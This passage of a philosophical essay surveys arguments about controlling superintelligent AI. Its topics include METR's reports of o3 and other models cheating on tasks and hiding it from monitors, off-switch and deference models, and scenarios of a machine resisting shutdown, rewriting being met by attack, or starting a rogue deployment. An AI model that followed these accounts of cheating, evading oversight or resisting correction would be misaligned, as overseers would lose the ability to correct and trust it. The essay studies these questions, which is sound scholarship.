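Letting the models reason first helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict in that a fall from 50 to 48 per cent is enough to fail, but lenient in that a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. So these models seem to have preferences of a sort, but less orderly ones than the earlier result suggested.

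Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They ran the same tasks many times and divided each model's error into a consistent part and an erratic part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 0. A system that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, because its answers never vary. A system that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average to 0. Hägele and colleagues expect a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal to resemble the first, and an incoherent system to resemble the second.

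Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was erratic. In one family of models, larger models were less erratic on easy questions. They were also more erratic on the hardest questions, though this result was less clear. The researchers conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

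That conclusion seems too quick. The erratic share of errors can rise even while erratic errors become rarer. If the consistent part falls from 6 to 1 and the erratic part from 4 to 2, the erratic share rises from 40 to 67 per cent, although erratic error has halved. Varied mistakes can also come from a steady aim, as when a weak chess player loses in many different ways while always trying to win. And some failures are highly consistent. On one of METR's research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

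The measurements are evidence against treating today's models as if they had one precise goal that they would protect above all else. They are less reassuring about accidents, because an erratic system with access to important machinery could do a lot of harm without having any particular goal.

### Thorstad's argument from degree

David Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but questions whether those goals will be wrong enough to cause catastrophe. He says instrumental convergence covers several claims of different strength. It is fairly easy to show that power would help with many goals, and harder to show that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals,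 but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

So an ordinary flaw in a machine's goals doesn't lead to disaster. A machine that attached slightly too much value to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, a machine would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to some other goal that it outweighed everything else. Thorstad sees no good reason to expect either.

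Thorstad considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. This might happen if people had to write the machine's goal as a simple formula, but Thorstad says we can't assume that a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with this aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives. It also explained why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

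Thorstad expects such errors to become fewer and less varied as systems grow more capable and encounter more situations in training, much as they do in humans. Many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and he says that "no extant example of goal misgeneralization comes close" to what the argument for catastrophe requires.

Thorstad also thinks the mathematical theorems can't fill the gap. Turner's result that most reward functions favour staying switched on depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most agents will go there and stay, so designers could make machines safe just by telling them about it. If this seems absurd, that is presumably because a sophisticated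 agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent would do.

Counting the values an agent might have had doesn't show which values it is likely to have. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, most ways of reassigning the values would favour some crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values weren't drawn at random. The same is true of a machine's values if it can learn about morality and its designers choose its training reasonably well.

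*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes Gallow's arguments and Thorstad's earlier ones as mainly negative, meaning that they find a lack of support for the claim that machines will seek power but don't try to prove it false. Most of this argument is negative in the same way. Thorstad says that the case for danger needs more substantive assumptions about how people build and train the machines.

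### Whether explaining a mistake shows a motive to avoid it

GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it wouldn't misunderstand a request to cure cancer, but much weaker evidence about what would motivate it. METR found that models can describe which behaviour is undesirable, claim that they would never cheat because their training has made them safe, and then cheat. GPT-4o also had nothing to gain by recommending the tumours in a conversation about a hypothetical cure, whereas o3 had a score to improve when it cheated.

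Jose and Stastny's experiment supports the same conclusion. Their model explained and defended a view of cheating that didn't predict how training would change its conduct. Models' statements do sometimes match their behaviour. For example, a model that calls a request harmful often refuses it. But an experimenter has to test whether they match in situations where the model has some incentive to act otherwise.

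Thorstad's point about degree is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what GPT-4o said. METR calls the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)", and cheating on a test is far less harmful than giving everyone tumours. Framing a colleague for a crime is worse than cheating, but it happened in a simulated office, after training that had rewarded cheating. None of these cases shows a model so unconcerned about people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to achieve its goal.

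Thorstad's expectation that errors will shrink with ability has less support. In the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the model with more reasoning training gamed its tasks more often. Sol, a much newer model than o3, had the highest rate of detected cheating that METR had seen. These studies measured how often models misbehave, not how badly, so Thorstad could still be right that the worst errors are becoming less likely.

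There is also a limit to how bad an error current systems could have shown. If a clerk steals stamps, we can't tell from that whether he would steal a million pounds if someone gave him the keys to the vault, or be horrified at the idea.

### From current systems to a superintelligence

These tests are fairly good evidence that understanding what a user wants does not always bring the motive to do it, since o3 could recognise what a user intended and still do something else. Greater intelligence would presumably improve a machine's understanding further, so a superintelligence now seems unlikely to fail simply because it takes words too literally.

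It is much harder to infer how likely a superintelligence is to have dangerous goals. Most current models do roughly what people want most of the time, but, as with GPT-4, this good behavior is only modest evidence while people can still notice and correct the models' failures. The misconduct is no better a guide to the distant future. Developers might stop rewarding results so crudely or find better ways of checking them, and what a model learned from flawed programming tests might have little to do with the goals of a system built quite differently.

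OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol and two smaller related models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so by OpenAI's account they were not close to starting the runaway process that Good described. But a system can escape control in a limited way long before it can start that process. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone knowing.

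The experiments supply some of the assumptions about training that Thorstad finds missing. Rewarding measurable results seems to make models more inclined to pursue the measure, and cheating can lead to other misconduct. Whether this would scale up to catastrophe depends partly on how developers respond. METR recommends that they fix the flaw in the scoring. It warns that having a second model watch for cheating and penalise what it finds also rewards cheating that the second model can't detect. A sharp fall in visible cheating could therefore mean that a model had stopped cheating or had become better at hiding it. METR says that tests before release can't determine which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

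## Making the designers' intention itself the goal

If a superintelligence would know what its designers meant, the designers could try giving it the goal of doing what they meant. Such a machine would score the three plans in the earlier paperclip table by their intended value and run the factory normally. Several proposals take this approach, but they differ over whose intentions count and how the machine learns them.

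### Leaving the values to be worked out

In his 2014 book, Bostrom recommends "indirect normativity", in which the designers describe a process for finding out what is good and leave the machine to carry it out, instead of writing down what is good themselves. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. For example, if you ask a friend to pass the water jug and she knows it contains bleach, she should refuse, because you would want her to if you knew.

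This approach is attractive because nobody has to get morality right at the start. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, retells Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence with their own values, it might have preserved slavery forever. Our descendants will probably find some of our values just as bad, so it seems better to let the machine's values develop as ours do.

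But people might still disagree after this extrapolation. A devout Catholic and a committed atheist might each learn a great deal and end up disagreeing more. Before the machine could help, the designers would have to make the moral decisions of whose wishes count and what the machine should do when those wishes conflict.

The process is also hard to write down. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, suggests that a rule for working out our values from evidence is probably much simpler than a full statement of them. But it adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed, and that extrapolated volition didn't seem possible to write as a simple function of a machine's sense data.

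### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley have a more precise proposal, called assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

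*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show how this could make a machine accept being switched off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose it assigns an 80 per cent chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance to it being worth −20.

| Choice | Expected value |
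|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let an unerring person decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, because that person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

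If lightning cut the machine's power at random half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting for the lightning would be worth only half of 4. So the machine would have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the person. This machine is an important exception to the argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist shutdown, and the exception doesn't require the machine to value being switched off.

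People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, and the machine then does better by acting without permission. Sometimes we would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

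### When deference ends

How many mistakes the machine will tolerate depends on how confident it is that the action is good. If the probability *p* it assigns to this is high enough that acting is better than switching off, it defers only while the error rate *e* is below 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
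| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

A machine that is certain it is right won't defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This matters mainly when the machine is overconfident. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and doing nothing 0. The machine is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, but the true chance is 80 per cent, and the people it could defer to err 5 per cent of the time. The machine will act at once, which has an expected value of 4, although deferring would have been worth 7.4.

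The machine's confidence depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs about human preferences before it sees the evidence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that leaving possible preferences out of the machine's model can make it overconfident and less obedient than it should be. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Neth describes Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking.

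Alice's answer could mislead Rob because he misheard her, or because she was lying or deceiving herself. Designers might try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but a machine with such a poor grasp of human psychology would be bad at many other things. Rob can also ask Alice and then ignore her answer. Hearing it can't hurt him if he is free to disregard it, but deferring to her means doing what she says.

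Neth accepts that a machine with good reason to think Alice is mistaken can be reasonable in overruling her, if its prior is reasonable. But designers turned to assistance games because they couldn't specify human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. This seems right, and it matters more when the stakes are higher than a hotel bill, as in one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

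Ordinary programming mistakes can also remove a machine's reason to defer to people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine choosing between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky plan has, but a wrong sign in the machine's code makes it score the −50 as +54. The machine now prefers the risky plan whatever the person says, and it has no reason to obey an order to shut down. Carey gets a better result by adding a separate piece of code that always obeys the order, but the faulty machine then avoids any situation in which people can give the order. He also considers rewarding the machine exactly as much for shutting down as it expects to get from carrying on. Even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the shutdown button's parts, then gives it a reason to get rid of the button.

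Making the machine very uncertain about what its owner wants doesn't solve this, because the machine also has to be useful. A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies lowers the value of what the machine does, and that the loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from.

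### Learning everything and then not asking

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that can study people for long enough will learn all it can about their preferences, and then has nothing to gain by asking. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now so that it can act on what it learns later.

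If the machine started with a good prior, it will end up wanting what we want, and the loss of deference won't do much harm. According to Arbital, a good enough prior would reduce the whole problem to building a machine that has it. The danger is that the machine is uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to study our tastes because it doesn't know which colour that is, but it won't learn from studying colours that we don't want the paperclips.

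"The Off-Switch Game" also models only one person and leaves adding a second to future work. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to Alice and −15 to Bob. If Alice holds the switch, she lets the plan go ahead, and her approval gives the machine no information about the plan's effect on Bob. If they both hold switches, Bob can also block a plan worth −1 to him and +1,000 to her. Even with exact knowledge of what each of them wants, the machine would still need a rule for weighing one against the other, and somebody has to choose that rule, as with extrapolated volition.

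### Herd's point about timing

In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Seth Herd suggests using the machine's understanding to set its goal. He agrees with Mitchell's critics that understanding what people want doesn't make a machine want it. But he thinks those critics have often wrongly concluded that the machine's understanding can't help its designers.

This depends on when the designers have to fix the goal. A system that could jump unpredictably from knowing little to outwitting everyone might escape if its designers let it learn before giving it a goal. They would therefore have to fix its goal, or the rewards that shape it, while it still understood almost nothing, as with Bensinger's seed. Herd argues that neural networks improve fairly predictably, at least below human level, so developers can pause training when a network understands human values quite well but isn't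 yet too powerful to control.

Developers can then "point" the system's motivation at a concept it already has. Herd sees reinforcement learning from human feedback as a weak form of this and doesn't consider it sufficient on its own. A limited number of human judgements can shape a language model's behaviour widely because the model already has the relevant concepts. Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, has a plan in which developers would get a system to think about human flourishing, record which parts of the network became active, and connect them to the part that decides what the system values.

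Herd's other suggestion is to build an agent around a language model and give it goals in plain English. His example goals are to do what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants and to make the world a better place. These goals could conflict, and Herd says that choosing the wording is a real problem. Like Loosemore, he thinks it is plausible to build a machine that works out what its makers intend and checks with them when it seems likely to go against their wishes.

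Herd is right that the order matters, for the reason Pressman gave. But an English sentence guides an agent only if the agent is already disposed to act on what the sentence means, and training has to produce that disposition. Training can fail to do so, as o3's cheating showed. Checking with people has the same limitation, because the machine must be disposed to check and to describe its plans honestly.

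Herd claims only that these methods could produce a loose alignment in situations like those in training. He leaves open whether it would survive further learning, changes the system makes to itself, or unfamiliar circumstances. His plan also requires developers to recognise the right moment to pause and to pause when it comes.

### Constitutions and specifications

Developers already write their intentions down in plain language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar document for its own models. When instructions conflict, the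 model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher-authority ones, so a literal reading isn't supposed to be enough.

Anthropic attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. On this account, a model could know enough and still behave unsafely because it has the wrong values. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

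That priority is meant to fill a gap in the off-switch game, where a machine stops deferring once it is confident enough. Claude is supposed to accept correction even when it is confident. In this respect the constitution resembles Carey's separate code for obeying shutdown orders. But Carey wanted to rely on one small part that engineers could verify, whereas Anthropic instils the priority by training. It instils Claude's values in much the same way, so a flaw in the training could affect both the values and the priority meant to guard against them.

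A constitution specifies a goal, but the trained model may acquire a different one, just as officials may ignore a country's constitution. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that language models are good at doing what people mean and that telling them to do so helps, but he doubts it will ultimately be enough as they become more capable.

### Agar's case for expecting a solution

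These proposals reduce how much designers have to specify, but each still requires them to instil something correctly. Agar expects them to succeed, because the early machines will be too clumsy to hide any mistakes the designers make.

If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and fix it. A machine assigned to study cancer might decide to cause cancer instead, but to succeed it would have to understand how people would react if a computer suddenly recommended tobacco and sunbeds. Agar expects machines to restrain one another as they become more capable, much as human communities restrain their violent members.

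Agar also says that programmers can rewrite any "offending lines of code", which is harder now than it sounded in 2016. A neural network has no line of code that makes it ram people, and METR warns that training against visible misconduct can teach a model to hide it. Agar's expectation of repeated attempts is more plausible. Herd relies on a similar idea, and developers have found and corrected many faults in systems that were too weak to stop them. But that success is limited evidence about machines that can predict what their developers will look for.

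### Arguments that control is impossible

Rudnick argues that solving the control problem is logically impossible. In simplified form, his argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human.
2. To control it, somebody has to limit what it can do.
3. Only something at least as intelligent as a superintelligence can limit what it does.
4. So a human who controlled one would be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the first step.

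The argument depends mostly on its third step. Rudnick accepts that less intelligent things can sometimes control more intelligent ones. For example, a parasitic fungus makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, then grows out of the ant's body. But he thinks a superintelligence would find a way around any limit we set, and compares controlling one to playing chess against AlphaZero, which no human can beat in a fair game.

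This comparison assumes that the machine is playing against us. If its designers succeeded in making their intention its goal, it wouldn't be trying to get round them. Rudnick considers this possibility, and the possibility that a superintelligence might agree to our limits. He calls both insignificant forms of control, because significant control has to last as long as the machine does, and these would last only as long as the machine wanted them to. Even a cosmic ray, he says, could change its goal by altering one bit of its memory.

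At most, this shows that we could never be certain a good goal would last. To show that control is logically impossible, Rudnick would have to show that such a goal couldn't last, and his argument doesn't. His standard is also very demanding, since it implies that nobody significantly controls a pocket calculator, which a cosmic ray could also alter.

Arguments from computability theory are more rigorous. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that there can't be a perfect safety checker, one that determines whether any given program would ever harm people. If there were, we could add an instruction to the end of any harmless program to do something harmful, and the combined program would cause harm exactly when the original program stops. The checker could then be used to determine whether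 the original stops, which Turing proved is impossible to do in every case.

This proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, and they can refuse to run anything they can't verify. They might find that they can't verify any superintelligence worth having, but this proof doesn't show that.

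### Why neither view dissolves the problem

If Agar is right, designers will probably find a way to control a superintelligence. They will still have solved a real problem, as the engineers who built longer-lasting car batteries did. If everyone dismissed the problem because a solution was likely, no one would solve it.

Rudnick's conclusion sounds more like the charge that the problem is incoherent, because he thinks "a superintelligence controlled by humans" is a contradiction in terms. But Malík thinks the idea of the dangerous machine is itself contradictory, which would mean that the machine can't exist and we needn't worry about it. The machine could still exist if Rudnick is right, and nobody could control it, so his argument gives us little reason to dismiss the problem.

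An impossibility proof also applies only to the kind of control it defines. Sadi Carnot showed in the nineteenth century that there is a limit to how much work any engine can get from heat, but engineers still had good reason to build more efficient engines. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about how hard it is to design a competent agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing. It likewise suggests using the theorems to guide the search for a solution, since they identify which conditions a designer would have to give up.

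## Controlling a tool or dealing with a person

Designers who want a superintelligence to do what they mean have to give it the right motives. The American philosopher John Searle denied that a computer could have any motives. In an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books, he concluded that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us on their own are "not a real danger". Malík rejects this argument, but he uses part of it to argue that the control problem conflates two different problems.

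### Searle's review

Searle distinguishes between observer-independent things, such as mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and observer-relative things, such as money, which exist only because people treat them in a certain way. He thinks consciousness is observer-independent and a computer's calculations are observer-relative. When you add 2 and 2, you really are calculating, but a pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical changes that count as addition because people interpret them that way. In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he said the same of all information, which books and computers contain only in a sense that depends on conscious minds.

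The review builds on Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument, which imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a set of rules in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back sensible answers. He doesn't understand the questions or the answers, and Searle thinks a computer running a program understands no more than he does. Searle argues that a computer without consciousness can't have real beliefs or desires, so it can't decide to destroy us. He accepts that people could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he says the motive would then belong to the programmers.

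Levine agrees in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, and says our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our tables and chairs. He notes that Searle doesn't directly address the view that consciousness simply emerges from complex information processing, but asks why, if that view were right, a mouse would be conscious and his laptop would not.

Searle accepts that an artificial brain might produce consciousness without living tissue, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle. But it would have to reproduce what a brain does, not just simulate it. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) treats this as the important question and the remarks about calculators as a quibble over words. Searle's reassurance also doesn't cover such a brain, because whoever built it might give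 it real motives, including bad ones.

### Danger without malice

Searle says that if we're worried about a malicious superintelligence, the malice has to be real, so he doesn't accept the reply that only behaviour matters. He does grant that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious.

But Bostrom's paperclip machine isn't malicious. As MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) points out, Bostrom's book takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A footnote adds that it also doesn't matter for his purposes whether the machine's thoughts are really about anything. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know where the knight was likely to go next, and wouldn't be comforted to hear that Deep Blue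 wasn't really playing chess. In 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, and nobody thinks the software wanted to hurt the firm.

Searle also wrote that if a machine's inner processes are wrong, its behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger lies in the behaviour. They seem to be answering different questions. Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and a machine that only imitated one would be a failure. Hibbard was discussing danger, and a person standing in front of a driverless car is in danger if it won't stop, whatever its inner processes are.

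Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* gives the most detailed reply. Searle had admitted that a computer program could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would need internal structures that function like our beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires" ("z" for "zombie"). A chess program that improves by playing against itself may start to favour positions with both its rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. Searle can insist that this is only a z-desire, but the program will still move its rooks there. A paperclip machine could form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way.

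Searle's argument is not reassuring even if a machine needs consciousness to plan as well as we do, as a defender could argue. MIRI admits that we can't rule this out, but any superintelligence would then be conscious, and on Searle's own view it could have real motives. If planning that well doesn't require consciousness, an unconscious machine could plan well enough to be dangerous. It is also unclear how Searle gets from today's programs to all possible ones. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) notes that Searle compares human thought with a laptop's spell-checker and concludes that no computer could ever have psychological states.

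Malík gives two reasons of his own for finding the argument inadequate. First, he says we judge whether other people are conscious by interpreting their behaviour, so their consciousness depends on an observer just as a computer's does. This seems wrong. A dentist has to infer your toothache from what you say and do, but you have it whether or not the dentist notices. His second reason is much better. If an unconscious machine has no motives of its own, somebody has to supply them. In the paperclip story, the designer gives the machine its goal, and the story is about what the machine then does.

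### Malík's two problems

Malík does think we can learn something about interpretation from Searle's argument. If an unconscious machine can't really interpret what we say, it lacks an important human ability, so it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence. Malík calls it a "limited superintelligence", a machine that surpasses us in only some areas. He thinks the paperclip machine is probably one of these. It is dangerous because it can't tell what its designer meant, but the same limits might make it less of a threat, because it would be bad at predicting what people will do.

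Malík sees controlling such a machine as an engineering problem, the problem of pointing a tool at the right target. He thinks engineers should stop describing the tool as having motives.

He expects a true superintelligence to be a person, with beliefs, motives and moral responsibility, and thinks it would also need a body. Controlling it would be an ethical or political problem, like getting a very powerful individual to respect other people's interests. We would have to appeal to it and negotiate, rather than simply give it orders. He is fairly optimistic about this, because people already get along with geniuses whose thinking they can't follow. We wouldn't have to understand the superintelligence completely, he says, as long as it could tell us what it valued.

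Malík says that only tools can be operated and only persons can be guided by norms. His opponents therefore have to either treat a superintelligence as a tool and stop talking about its motives, or treat it as a person and give up the idea that it would be radically unlike us.

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes tools from agents in a similar way. A tool carries out a command automatically, while an agent decides what the command means and whether to obey it, so people would have to negotiate with an agent. Bruiger thinks real agents are systems that produce and maintain themselves, as living things do, and that their final goal is to go on existing. Other machines would protect themselves only if someone told them to. Bruiger says it would be "an insane human decision" if Deep Blue took over the internet to play better chess.

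That last claim is too strong. Nobody told Häggström's chess program to put its rooks on the c-file, or o3 to cheat on METR's tasks. A chess program also defends its queen without valuing the queen for its own sake. A system that chooses actions by their results can protect whatever helps it get those results, including itself, without being alive. Bruiger recognises that the line is hard to draw for neural networks, because nobody knows in advance what program they contain.

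### Systems that are both made and reasoned with

Current language models fit neither side of Malík's division well. They can usually work out what a user meant, which his limited superintelligence can't do, but few people would hold them morally responsible for their mistakes. Even if, as Malík could argue, models without consciousness don't really interpret anything, they can still answer questions about our intentions correctly, and a more capable machine could use the same ability to outwit us.

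His claim that we can operate only tools is also doubtful. People sometimes succeed in controlling one another through drugs, brainwashing and deception. We object because it is wrong to treat a person like that, and we would have little reason to say so if such control were impossible. If a superintelligence were a person, designing its motives might wrong it. That would be a serious moral objection to building one, but it wouldn't show that designers couldn't shape its motives.

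Parents shape a child's character long before the child can argue with them, and later they shape it while also reasoning with the child. AI developers already do something similar. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives reasons for the conduct it wants, which treats Claude as someone who can follow an argument. Anthropic also uses the same document in training to adjust the network that will respond to the argument.

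The two methods can affect each other. When Jose and Stastny told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, this changed how the training affected its other behavior. Documents that argued for cheating didn't have the same benefit, even though the model seemed to agree with them.

If you give a colleague a reason and she isn't convinced, you may learn that the reason was a bad one. But if a model isn't convinced, its developer can train it until it agrees. The developer then learns little from its agreement about whether the reason was good, and perhaps not much about what the model will do.

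### Who chooses the motives

Politics usually starts with people who already want things. People who write a constitution can divide power so that ambitious politicians keep each other in check, but they can't decide how ambitious the next generation will be. Schools and propaganda influence what people want, though slowly and unreliably. A developer can train an AI system, test it, discard it, and train another with different rewards. Today's training methods are unreliable too, but no government has ever had that kind of influence over its citizens' motives.

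So even if a superintelligence turned out to be a person, somebody would first have influenced what that person wanted. Those wants would affect whether Malík's proposal to negotiate could work, because a negotiation succeeds only if each side can offer something the other wants. You could offer a paperclip maximiser steel, but an appeal to fairness would persuade it only if being fair led to more paperclips.

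Totschnig would reply that a fully autonomous machine would revise its goals, so the ones its designers chose might not last. But the goals it ended up with could still depend on the ones it started with. Similarly, people who grow up in a religious sect sometimes leave it, but their upbringing often still affects what they believe afterwards.

### Peace under mutual vulnerability

Totschnig thinks the main task is to establish peaceful coexistence between intelligent agents who can harm each other. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom have worried about a machine carrying out its task in unexpected ways and neglected the danger that it might see humanity as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate us. If each side can destroy the other, the result could be all-out war, and looking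 for ways to control the machine might cause that war. Totschnig (2025) makes the case again in a journal article with the same title.

The charge of neglect seems exaggerated, since MIRI quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which a machine that calculates pi has a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself. But Totschnig's point about provocation is important. The table illustrates how provocation could work, using invented numbers for the value of each outcome to the machine.

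| | People don't attack | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Machine doesn't attack | 10 | 0 |
| Machine attacks | 8 | 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for this machine, and being attacked while it does nothing is the worst. If *q* is the probability that people will attack, keeping the peace is worth 10(1 − *q*) and attacking is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. The machine does better by keeping the peace when *q* is below 50 per cent, so people can prevent a war by convincing it that they're unlikely to attack.

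Now suppose people plan to rewrite the machine's goals. Peace would then be worth less to it, say 4 instead of 10, so attacking would be the better choice whatever the value of *q*. Trying to control the machine would make it prefer attack, when it would otherwise have preferred peace.

Conflict can also break out without any attempt at control. Totschnig links the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The payoffs here create that dilemma if a successful attack is worth 12 to the machine instead of 8, and people are in the same position. Reassurance no longer helps, because the machine would attack even if it were certain that people were peaceful.

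These numbers depend on what the machine wants, which designers may be able to influence. Suppose they give it enough concern for people that destroying a peaceful humanity is worth −50 to it. It would then attack only if it were about 97 per cent sure that people were going to attack first. If people planned to rewrite its goals, so that peace was again worth only 4, the figure would still be about 96 per cent. Totschnig's warning therefore applies mainly to attempts to contain or change a machine that already has its own goals, and less to giving a machine good motives in the first place. This distinction is less clear for language models, because developers keep training a model after it understands a good deal about what they're doing.

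Peace of this kind also depends on both sides staying vulnerable. At first a superintelligence would probably need people to run its power stations and make its chips, so it would have something to lose. But this dependence would give it a reason to build robots to do those jobs and to put copies of itself out of people's reach. It might not keep a promise it had made while weak once it became strong. People who foresaw this might be tempted to attack while they still could, which would make war more likely. Malík's example of geniuses doesn't help here, because even the cleverest human being needs other people and can be outnumbered.

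Mutual vulnerability might last longer if progress were slow, or if several superintelligences restrained one another, though people might matter little in an agreement among machines. Once people could no longer harm the machine, they might also have little to offer it, and whether it left them alone would depend on its motives.

A political problem would remain even if those motives were good. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master still isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Humanity would be in a similar position if it survived only because a superintelligence was kind to it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. If the machine really let people switch it off, it wouldn't be our master in this sense, but whoever controlled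 the switch might be.

Redescribing the control problem therefore changes it but does not eliminate it. Malík himself says that if the machine is a limited superintelligence, a more general control problem remains, which is deciding what motives to give it, although he doubts that "motives" is the right word for what such a machine would have. If it is a person, he leaves open whether it would be willing to do what we ask. Totschnig's account adds a danger that engineers could easily overlook, but the peace he envisions would still depend on how much the machine valued it, and the machine's builders would have had the first chance to influence that.
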